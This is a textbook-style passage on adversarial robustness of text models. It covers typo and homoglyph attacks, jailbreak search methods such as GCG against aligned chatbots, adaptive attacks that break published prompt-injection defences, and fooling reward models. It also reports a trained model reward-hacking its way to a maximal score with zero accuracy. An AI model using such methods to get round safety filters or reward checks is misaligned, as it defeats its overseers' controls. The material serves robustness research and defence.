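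Jailbreaks, such as the rewritten requests that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, need a different check, in which a judge compares the model's reply with the original request instead of the rewritten one. The attacker can change the wording and even make the request look harmless, as long as the reply provides what the original request asked for. But a rewrite can also get a reply by asking for something milder, and that isn't a valid attack.

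## Misspellings, look-alike characters and token boundaries

An attacker can also keep every word of a text and change only the spelling. A reader understands "asssembly" at once and may not notice the extra letter. Because of that letter, though, a language model can receive two tokens, one of them very rare, instead of one familiar token.

### One extra letter

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. The string "asssembly" is at distance 1 from "assembly", while "assmebly" is at distance 2, because swapping two neighbouring letters takes two replacements. There are 433 strings of lower-case letters at distance 1 from "assembly", and hardly any besides "assemble" are English words.

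Most current language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. To build one, designers split a large collection of text into bytes, then repeatedly join the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. The tokenizer processes new text by applying the same joins in the same order. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" becomes a single token, but the misspelling "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly". Pieces like "sembly" enter the vocabulary as steps towards longer words. They seldom appear on their own in ordinary text, so the model gets little training on their embeddings.

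Older classifiers had a worse problem, because many used a fixed dictionary of whole words and gave every other string the same "unknown" embedding. "Terible" and "wonderfl" would therefore get the same embedding. A misspelt word almost never matched a dictionary entry, since there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters.

### Random errors in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three translation systems on misspelt text. In one test, they swapped two inner letters in every word of at least four letters. In another, they replaced one letter in each word with a neighbour on the keyboard. In a third, they replaced about 40% of the German words with real errors from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing. The table gives BLEU scores for German to English, which measure how closely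 a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the system reads | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of words | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Words, with vectors built from their letters | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Single characters | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |

Nobody chose these errors to mislead the systems, but there were far more of them than in ordinary writing. A German speaker easily translated a passage with scrambled letters that all three systems failed to translate. The character-based system has no rare tokens, so rare tokens can't be the only cause. It was trained on clean text, and the misspellings broke up the letter sequences it had learned to recognise.

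### Edits chosen to fool a classifier

An attacker can place errors where they do the most damage, and so needs far fewer of them. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) first finds the sentences and words that contribute most to the classifier's answer. It then tries five edits on each important word and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. For "foolish", the edits might produce "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly".

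TextBugger fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifiers on every IMDB film review it attacked, and human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of its altered texts. Some of its edits replace whole words, as in the example with "silly", so misspellings alone might not have achieved these results.

DeepWordBug, which Ji Gao and colleagues published in the same year, also edits the characters of important words. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested it on BERT in *Perturbations in the Wild*, and it succeeded on 50% to 68% of texts in three abuse-detection tasks. The version they tested relied on look-alike characters, which are much easier to undo than misspellings.

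### Different characters, same display

Computers store text as numbers, using the Unicode standard to assign one to each character. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart have different numbers, although most fonts draw them the same way. Unicode also includes characters that are invisible when displayed. An attacker can therefore change the encoded text without changing what a reader sees. This is the closest text equivalent to an imperceptible change in an image, and it can be even harder to notice because the displayed text may be identical in every pixel.

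Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four kinds of change:

- **Invisible characters** take up no space on the screen.
- **Look-alikes**, or homoglyphs, replace a letter with one from another script.
- **Reordering** uses the control characters meant for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic, so that the stored order differs from the displayed one.
- **Deletion** adds characters followed by backspaces, which remove them from the display but not from the stored text.

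In one example of reordering, a reader saw an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation gave the number as 4321.

Boucher and colleagues used a genetic search that needed only the models' outputs, and allowed up to five changes per text. They could make a model give a chosen answer about whether one sentence implies another up to 80% of the time. About 33% of attempts would count as successes without any changes, because one of the three possible target answers is the correct one. Sentences altered to fool Google's translation service also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa.

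All the tested systems were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, perhaps because their tokenizers discarded them. Deletion is harder to use in practice, because most programs don't copy deleted characters with the visible text.

Attacks that use look-alike or invisible characters remain practical. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that both kinds of character survived being sent through real messaging services and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

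### Misspellings that people really write

People misspell words to avoid filters by repeating letters ("diiirty"), adding hyphens ("de-pres-sion") or writing words as they sound ("republikan"). Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 such spellings from 18 million sentences, many of them from abusive comments. They grouped the spellings by a code that keeps the first letters of a word, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. "Dirty" and "dirrrty", for example, have the same code. Their attack, ANTHRO, replaces important words with spellings that have the same code and are within a small edit distance of the original word.

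Of TextBugger's misspellings of offensive words, 51.6% occurred in real comments on Reddit but only 7.1% in a collection of news comments. For ANTHRO, the figures were 82.4% and 55.7%. Human judges more often chose ANTHRO's texts as the ones that kept the original meaning and seemed written by a person.

The same study shows how much the choice of edits matters. Le and colleagues gave 200 toxic comments to Perspective, a Google service that detects abuse. They report a precision of 0.95, presumably the share it recognised, since every comment was toxic. The score fell to 0.90 when they replaced a quarter of each comment's words with randomly chosen human misspellings, and to 0.82 when they replaced half. It fell to 0.12 when they used an attack algorithm to choose the edits. The algorithm could also use TextBugger's edits, so the comparison isn't exact, but a large gap is to be expected.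 If 2% of a comment's possible misspellings change the answer, a random one works 2% of the time, while an attacker who can test them all will always find one that works.

### Current language models

Random typos hurt newer models much less than they hurt the translation systems of 2017. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their method, MulTypo, imitates slips on the keyboards used for 12 languages. With one typo for every ten words, the smallest instruction-trained Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. But the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, so size didn't help consistently. Qwen's loss also depended on the language, at 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

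Typos did the most harm in reasoning tasks, and the harm depended on their source as well as their number. The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on school-level mathematics problems.

| Source of errors | 1 per 10 words | 4 per 10 words | 7 per 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter changes | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Wikipedia edits | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| Simulated keyboard slips | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

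Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because their training data contains similar ones. The Wikipedia edits may do more damage than keyboard slips because some of them replace a word with one that means something different. MulTypo also doesn't change numbers, so if the random changes did, part of the gap comes from changes to the problems themselves.

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Broken Tokens?* by keeping the text the same but splitting it into different tokens, such as "c" and "at" instead of "cat". With randomly chosen splits, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Unfamiliar token boundaries therefore reduce performance, but far less than turning a word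 into an "unknown" token did.

Models may learn spelling because related words often have no tokens in common. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". Llama 3.1 could repeat 92% of words given to it as unusual tokens. But when Zheng and colleagues gave it a misspelt word and a correctly spelt word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelt, it was right only 55.8% of the time, close to chance.

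In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed this ability through the training of an OLMo model by measuring how far unusual tokens and typos moved the model's internal values from those for the original prompt. In every layer they examined except the last, both effects shrank during training but never disappeared.

The *LiteToken* experiments link some of the remaining damage to rare tokens. Misspellings like "asssembly" lowered the performance of two Qwen 3 models by 1.78% and 0.98%. Removing rare leftover tokens such as "sembly" from the vocabulary reduced these losses to 0.82% and 0.29%.

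There is less evidence about edits chosen to mislead current models. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Gan and colleagues in which minor misspellings, such as "libarary", significantly reduced the performance of both small and large models. Jain and colleagues cite a study by Geh and colleagues in which deliberately chosen token splits got past safety filters. That attack requires control over the tokens themselves, so someone who can submit only ordinary text can't use it.

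### What the remedies lose

The simplest defence is to correct the spelling first. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google's spell-checker and translation service. For French, human errors had lowered the BLEU score from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it only to 21.4. For German, correction raised it from 18.6 to 25.0, well below the 38.7 for clean text. For Czech, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because a misspelt Czech word often has many possible corrections. A spell-checker can also replace an unusual name with a common word, or remove a deliberate misspelling that carried part of the meaning.

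Unicode normalisation converts unusual characters to standard ones. Le and colleagues combined it with a spelling corrector and tested both against four attacks, including VIPER, which adds accents to letters. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over three tasks and two similar models, BERT and RoBERTa.

| Attack | No defence | Accents and look-alikes normalised | Spelling also corrected |
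|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 53.5% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 51.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| TextBugger | 80.7% | 81.0% | 66.3% |
| ANTHRO | 80.0% | 81.2% | 73.7% |

Normalisation works well against special characters but not against ordinary misspellings. It can also damage legitimate text, in ways that depend on the language. Removing accents makes the French words for fishing ("pêcher") and sinning ("pécher") identical. Converting every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would corrupt real Russian, and Persian needs some of the invisible characters that a filter might delete.

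Boucher and colleagues tried a more general method, turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software so that the model received only what a person would see. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alikes. But the software sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the BLEU score on that text by 6.2%.

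Training on misspelt text helps mainly with the kinds of errors it includes. When Belinkov and Bisk trained a French translation system on fully scrambled words, it scored 39.73 BLEU on scrambled words but only 3.11 on keyboard errors. Training on scrambled words, keyboard errors and human errors together raised the score to at least 31 on each, but lowered it on clean text from 42.54 to 36.97. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) had more success with artificial errors alone, recovering 20% to 50% of the BLEU score lost to human errors, with little effect on clean text. Its training errors included inserted letters, which Belinkov and Bisk's artificial errors did not.

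Byte-level models avoid token boundaries, so replacing one English letter with another changes only one unit of the input, and no word is unknown. But the character-based translator also failed on misspelt text, so finer units are not enough without suitable training. Look-alikes also remain a problem, because a Latin "a" takes one byte in UTF-8 and a Cyrillic one takes two. Byte-level models also have to process much longer inputs. For example, "assembly" becomes eight units instead of one.

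## Whether language models are robust or attacks on text are weak

When an attack on a language model fails, either no permitted input would have worked, or the search missed one that would have. For text, the second possibility is hard to rule out. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so an attacker who may add 30 of them can choose from about 10¹⁴¹ sequences, and even a search that uses a lot of compute usually tries fewer than a million.

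How much a failure reveals depends on how often the attack finds a working input when there is one. Call that rate s, and suppose both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand. After a failure, the probability that a working input exists is

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

The probability falls from 50% to about 5% if s is 95%, but only to 47% if s is 11%. In the second case, the failure is almost no evidence of robustness.

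### What the attacker wants from a generative model

An attack on a classifier has to keep the text's correct label, but a chatbot has no fixed list of labels. Its developers train it to avoid some kinds of output, which researchers call aligning the model, and the attacker looks for any input that produces one of them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, write the task as finding a text X such that

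$$\mathrm{Gen}(P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{\text{post}}) \in F$$

where Gen is the model's reply, ‖ joins pieces of text, and F is the set of forbidden outputs. The attacker can't change the earlier conversation, P_pre, or the text that follows X, P_post, which includes the marker that opens the model's turn.

This formula has no original text to perturb, so the attacker has no meaning to preserve and X can be gibberish. This avoids disputes over whether an altered text is still valid. But the attacker needs a particular kind of reply, whereas someone attacking a two-label classifier only has to switch its label.

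A user who attacks a chatbot has no reason to hide the attack. But someone who plants instructions in an email for another person's AI assistant to read (called prompt injection) may have to make them inconspicuous. Carlini and colleagues mostly wanted to know how badly a model could behave on any input, so they didn't require the attacks to be inconspicuous.

### The attacks of early 2023

Carlini and colleagues tested GBDA and ARCA, two attacks that use gradients to choose tokens. GBDA optimises a probability for every token, and ARCA, a relative of HotFlip, averages its estimates over random substitutions. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens in the middle of an otherwise ordinary conversation. The researchers ran both attacks on GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions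 and avoid harmful output.

| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna (aligned) | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

A low success rate can result from the difficulty of the search alone. In the first two columns, where the attacker's tokens came before the question, ARCA almost always failed even on LLaMA, which nobody had trained to resist. In the last two columns, ARCA's success rate falls from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, which suggests that alignment works, but a harder search could also explain the drop.

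### Planting solutions that are known to exist

To separate the two explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that certainly had a solution.

1. Take a piece of text that the model nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, either every possible sequence or a million random ones, and record how the model continues each time. After "The first name [Barack", the likely continuation is a closing bracket.
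3. Choose the rarest continuation as the target. The researchers fixed its frequency at one in a million.
4. Give the attack the target but not the sequence that produced it, and check whether it finds any sequence that works.

ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. In the smallest cases, the attacker controlled only two tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so if one in a million works, there are around 2,500 solutions. An attack that fails in such a case has missed all of them.

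These tests show that the attacks were weak, but not that Vicuna was vulnerable. They used GPT-2 and harmless target words because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. They were also deliberately hard, and ARCA did far better when it had to make GPT-2 produce toxic words. ARCA's 11.1% success rate therefore doesn't estimate how often it would find a working input for Vicuna, but it does make ARCA's failures on Vicuna poor evidence of robustness.

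### Attacking the same kind of model through pictures

Some language models also accept images. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, another layer maps those vectors into the language model's embedding space, and the model processes them alongside the text embeddings. Every step from pixel to reply has a gradient, so PGD works without rounding to real tokens.

Carlini and colleagues started from pictures of random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps, with no practical limit on the size of the change. The attack produced the chosen toxic output every time on all four systems they tried. The average ℓ2 change was 0.86 for LLaVA, about 2.6 for the two versions of Mini GPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter.

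Mini GPT-4 is the most informative case because its designers attached an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. The text attacks had succeeded on Vicuna at most 8% of the time, but suitable vectors from an image could make it produce almost anything, so its training had evidently not removed the ability to produce toxic text. Image vectors need not match any token, however, so there may have been no text with the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might find such text.

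### Stronger token searches

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the better attack, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023). In one test, they used it to choose 20 tokens meant to make a model output an exact harmful string, typically about 16 tokens long. The table gives the success rates on 100 strings.

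| Search method | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ (gradient descent on embeddings, with rounding) | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% |

AutoPrompt and GCG are nearly the same method. Both test 512 candidate texts at each step, but AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements at all positions. This difference raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 3% to 57%. Another attack, GBDA, never succeeded on these models, so testing with it alone would have made them seem perfectly robust.

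GCG's failures could also mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. GCG failed to make Llama 2 produce 43% of the target strings, after testing about 256,000 texts for each. Zou and colleagues also optimised attacks on open models and tried them on commercial ones. At least one of the attacks worked for 86.6% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Claude 2 may have been more robust, or the attacks may have suited the GPT models better because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers.

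Later planted tests show that even a good search starts to fail on short inputs. In *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025), the search is given the probabilities a model assigned to its output tokens and has to recover the exact input. On random inputs of one to ten tokens, the group's method recovered 79.5% from a model with 33 million parameters, about four times as many as the next-best method. Its success rate fell steeply as the inputs got longer.

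| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100% | 98.5% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 99.7% | 92.2% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 93.8% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every failure here is a failure of the search, because the input existed. The search has to find that original input, whereas any input that works is enough for a jailbreak. The task is also easier in one way, because the output probabilities provide a lot of information about how close the search is. For inputs of up to three tokens, Skapars and colleagues recovered 94.1% when the search used all the probabilities for 100 output tokens, but 16.7% when it used only the tokens themselves. Some of the searches that did not recover the original input may have found a different one with the same output.

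A larger search can remove most failures when it has enough information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructs a text from a model's internal values. The rate of exact recovery rose from 66.9% to 97.5% when the search could take up to twice as many steps and consider 10,000 candidate tokens at a time instead of 2,000, although the second test used fewer texts. In the failed cases, the right token had usually been near the top of the candidate list.

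### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many defences for language models have only faced easier tests, in which their designers tried a fixed list of old attacks or ran a standard search without adapting it to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the method to the defence. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model proposed the changes, and human attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

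| Defence | How it works | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
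| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison favours the participants, because only one of them had to succeed on each scenario. But it still works as a planted-solution test, with people supplying the solutions. Since a working input existed in every scenario, the search's 31% failure rate measures the weakness of the search, not the strength of the defence.

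Earlier attacks on these 12 defences therefore failed mainly because the attacks were weak. The results don't show that every defence will fail. They also don't show how much computing power an attack needs, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of it. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

### Successes that are not successes

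Evaluations can also overstate how well attacks work. A classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 replies to attacks, all flagged as harmful by one such judge, and agreed with it on only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other automated judges did little better than chance.

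The judge's errors favour attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful, so even a rare misjudgment is likely to turn up. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before a correction for such errors and the lowest afterwards. People checked only flagged replies, so the audit didn't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so misjudgments are unlikely to explain the high rates they found.

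### Embedding attacks and token attacks

Someone who has a model's weights can change the embeddings directly instead of searching for tokens. This is much faster, and it gives some idea of how the model would behave if token searches were better. A weak embedding attack still makes a model look robust, however. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) measured how often embedding attacks with different numbers of gradient steps succeeded on harmful requests.

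| Gradient steps | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 59.9% | 41.4% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 72.1% | 49.3% |

Their own method estimates the gradient from the model's internal values instead of computing it. On Qwen3, this cut the one-step attack's success rate from 12.6% to 6.8% but allowed about 60 attempts a second instead of 5, so it produced over six times as many successes per second.

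In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether embedding attacks can predict the results of text attacks. They ran six text attacks on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests, and counted the attacks as successful on a request if any of 727 prompts worked. The text attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, compared with about 5 for an embedding attack. Across models, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a linear correlation of up to 0.87.

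That correlation is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems, because sending the harmful request with no attack ranked models from different families even better, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Both quick tests may mostly measure how readily a model refuses. Beyer and colleagues show that embedding attacks help to compare models, but they don't show that each successful embedding has a counterpart in text.

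There is also a theoretical reason to expect harmful embeddings. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that a small change to a model's weights in the worst direction destroys its abilities, though most random changes of that size do no harm. Let W be the embedding table and x the list of 0s and a single 1 that selects a token, as in HotFlip. A harmful change δ_W to the table has the same effect as a change δₓ to the input if

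$$W\,\delta_x = \delta_W\,x$$

This equation has a solution whenever the embeddings span the whole space. But x + δₓ is generally not a list with a single 1, so it corresponds to a mixture of tokens rather than to any text. The argument doesn't cover the difficult step for text attacks, which is rounding the mixture to real tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that this rounding can destroy the effect.

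### Reward models

Reward models allow a more direct comparison. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores in training, so an attacker wants a high score for a bad answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. On one with 1.5 billion parameters, adding a single freely chosen embedding to flawed solutions raised the score substantially. A single real token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289. With 100 real tokens, the score reached 0.954, and the same tokens raised the score of flawed solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Text could therefore fool the model, but it took far more tokens than the one embedding.

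The same search failed on a Qwen reward model with 7 billion parameters, where the score fell from 0.658 with nothing added to 0.437 with the text the search found. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the model giving each solution the score of its worst step, so improving one step doesn't help if another gets worse. But when they trained a small language model to maximise the Qwen model's score, it reached the maximum of 1.0 within about 100 training steps. It had learned to answer every problem with one opening sentence that contained no mathematics, and its accuracy was zero.

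The Qwen model was therefore easy to fool, though not necessarily with the inputs that the first search covered. That search could only add tokens to a flawed solution, while the trained model could replace the whole solution. Anyone who calls a model robust has to specify which inputs it is robust to.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), reward models give high scores to answers so bad that nobody could dispute the error. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model whose output passed through a fixed token substitution, which turned it into gibberish. The training needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients. Against a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, all 800 gibberish answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, averaging 43.78 against 17.48. Random tokens averaged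 −3.42 and never outscored GPT-5's answers. Strange text alone is clearly not enough to fool the reward model, and a test with random gibberish would have suggested that it was safe.

A reward model is easier to attack than a chatbot in one respect. It returns a number for every attempt, so the attacker can tell when a change helps a little, whereas a chatbot's refusals may all look alike.

### What would settle the matter

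A failed attack would be much better evidence that a model is robust if researchers first showed that the attack finds planted solutions on the same model, with targets of similar length and rarity. Finding solutions by brute force takes a lot of compute on large models, but researchers can instead test the attack against inputs that people have already found. Carlini and colleagues proposed such tests as a minimum requirement for any attack used to evaluate robustness.

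Researchers who report that an attack failed also need to state how much computation it used and whether its success rate was still rising when they stopped. In the embedding attacks on Qwen2.5, for example, the rate rose from 59.9% to 72.1% between the fifth step and the tenth, so stopping at five would have made the model look more robust than it was. Having people check a sample of the replies, including those the automated judge labels harmless, would show how accurate the reported rate is.

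If a strong attack with a large budget fails, a working adversarial input is less likely to exist, but ruling one out requires a proof that covers every permitted input. If an attacker can choose 30 tokens freely, the 10¹⁴¹ possible sequences are too many to check one by one, so a proof has to cover many inputs at once or assume an attacker with far fewer choices.

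## Whether a finite set of edits makes text easier to defend

Some limits on an attacker's edits make text easier to defend. If an attacker may only replace words with synonyms from a fixed list, the number of altered texts is finite, and a defender can sometimes prove that none of them changes the model's answer. Such a proof is called a certificate, and a model has certified robustness on the inputs that have one.

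### Adding up the worst losses

Suppose a classifier gives each word in a film review a weight, adds up the weights, and calls the review favourable if the total is above zero. One review scores 1.2, and three of its words have permitted substitutes. The worst substitutes for these words lower the score by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. An attacker who makes all three changes still leaves a score of 0.2, so no combination of permitted edits can make the classifier call the review unfavourable. If each of the three words has eight substitutes, there are 728 possible altered reviews, but the defender can rule them all out by checking the weights of the 24 substitutes.

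The calculation is exact for this classifier because a word's weight doesn't depend on its neighbours. If the review had scored 0.9, the same three changes would have fooled the classifier.

In a deep network, the effect of one substitution depends on the other words, so the losses don't simply add up. A defender can still check every altered text if there are few enough. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for networks that read film-review sentences one character at a time. The attacker could replace up to three characters, each with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. For a sentence with 205 replaceable characters, the number of versions is

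$$1 + 205 + \binom{205}{2} + \binom{205}{3} = 1{,}436{,}026$$

This was the largest number in their tests. A fourth change would raise it to about 73 million.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every version is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
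| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained network seemed robust when tested with HotFlip, but the full check found typos that fooled it and that HotFlip had missed. For the network in the last row, the two tests gave the same result.

### Interval bounds

Longer texts have far too many versions to check one by one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight substitutes for each word of an IMDB review, which gave the median review 10³¹ versions. They used interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through the network instead of running each text separately.

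1. For each word, take the vectors of the word and all its substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every permitted vector.
2. For each unit in the next layer, calculate the lowest and highest value it could take for any point in the boxes.
3. Repeat this for every layer, up to the class scores.
4. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no combination of substitutions can change the answer.

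For a unit that computes a weighted sum, step 2 is simple. If input i can move by up to rᵢ either side of the middle of its range, the output can move by up to

$$\sum_i |w_i|\, r_i$$

This is the formula for the worst perturbation of a linear unit, with a separate limit for each input.

Huang and colleagues needed a different first step because their attacker could change only a few characters, whereas a box would allow every character to change at once. They took the region between the sentences with a single change and enlarged it to cover several changes. Bounding the network's output for a sentence then took two passes through the network, however many altered versions the sentence had.

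The bounds can be much wider than the true ranges, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how values are related. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next computes the sum and difference of those two results. The final values are 2x and 2y, so they lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats x + y and x − y as if they varied independently, and gives a range from −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. Each further pair of layers like this doubles that factor, so after 12 layers the range is 64 times too wide.

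When Jia and colleagues applied the bounds to an ordinarily trained convolutional network, they could certify only 0.1% of reviews. They therefore trained networks to minimize the sum of the usual loss and the worst loss that the bounds allowed, which made the bounds tighter. The share of certified reviews rose to 74.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The genetic attack left the network correct on 75.0% of the same 1,000 reviews, so its true robust accuracy on them is between 74.2% and 75.0%. The attack alone would have given only the upper limit. The certificates took 5 seconds to compute, while the attack took over three hours.

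These networks were shallow, and the method doesn't scale well to deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, because their width grows exponentially with the network's depth.

Headline figures from recent work on small networks need careful reading. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) limits how steeply a network's output can change and how quickly that slope can change. It reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a question-classification task. That figure isn't a certified rate, because it measures accuracy under one attack, particle swarm, on questions the network had already classified correctly. The network's clean accuracy was only 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training. If the attacked sample was typical, the network would correctly classify about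 57% of all questions under the attack.

### Voting over random copies

In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many random variants of a text, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote. This method doesn't require computing bounds inside the network. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the model's answer on the original text.

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2021, hides randomly chosen words in each copy. As *RobustMask* (2025) explains in applying the idea to search rankings, a copy with most of its words hidden is unlikely to show all the words that an attacker changed. Suppose a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and the attacker replaces d. The share of copies in which at least one replaced word stays visible is

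$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

The attack can affect only the copies that keep at least one replaced word. If Δ is the share of such copies, the attack can lower the correct class's share of the vote by at most Δ. In a 40-word article with 90% of the words hidden, each copy keeps four words. If the attacker replaces five words, Δ is about 43%, so a correct class that started with more than 93% of the vote still has a majority. This certificate covers replacements with any word, so it is broader than one limited to synonyms.

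Hiding so many words lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on news articles. With 90% of the words hidden, accuracy was 91.1% and more than half of the articles could withstand five replacements. With 40% hidden, accuracy was 96.2% and more than half could withstand one replacement. The bound above cannot support the one-replacement result, since a replaced word would stay visible in 60% of the copies. *MaskPure* says its own calculation, which follows RanMASK's, approximates one of the quantities involved, so these figures may be less strict than a proof.

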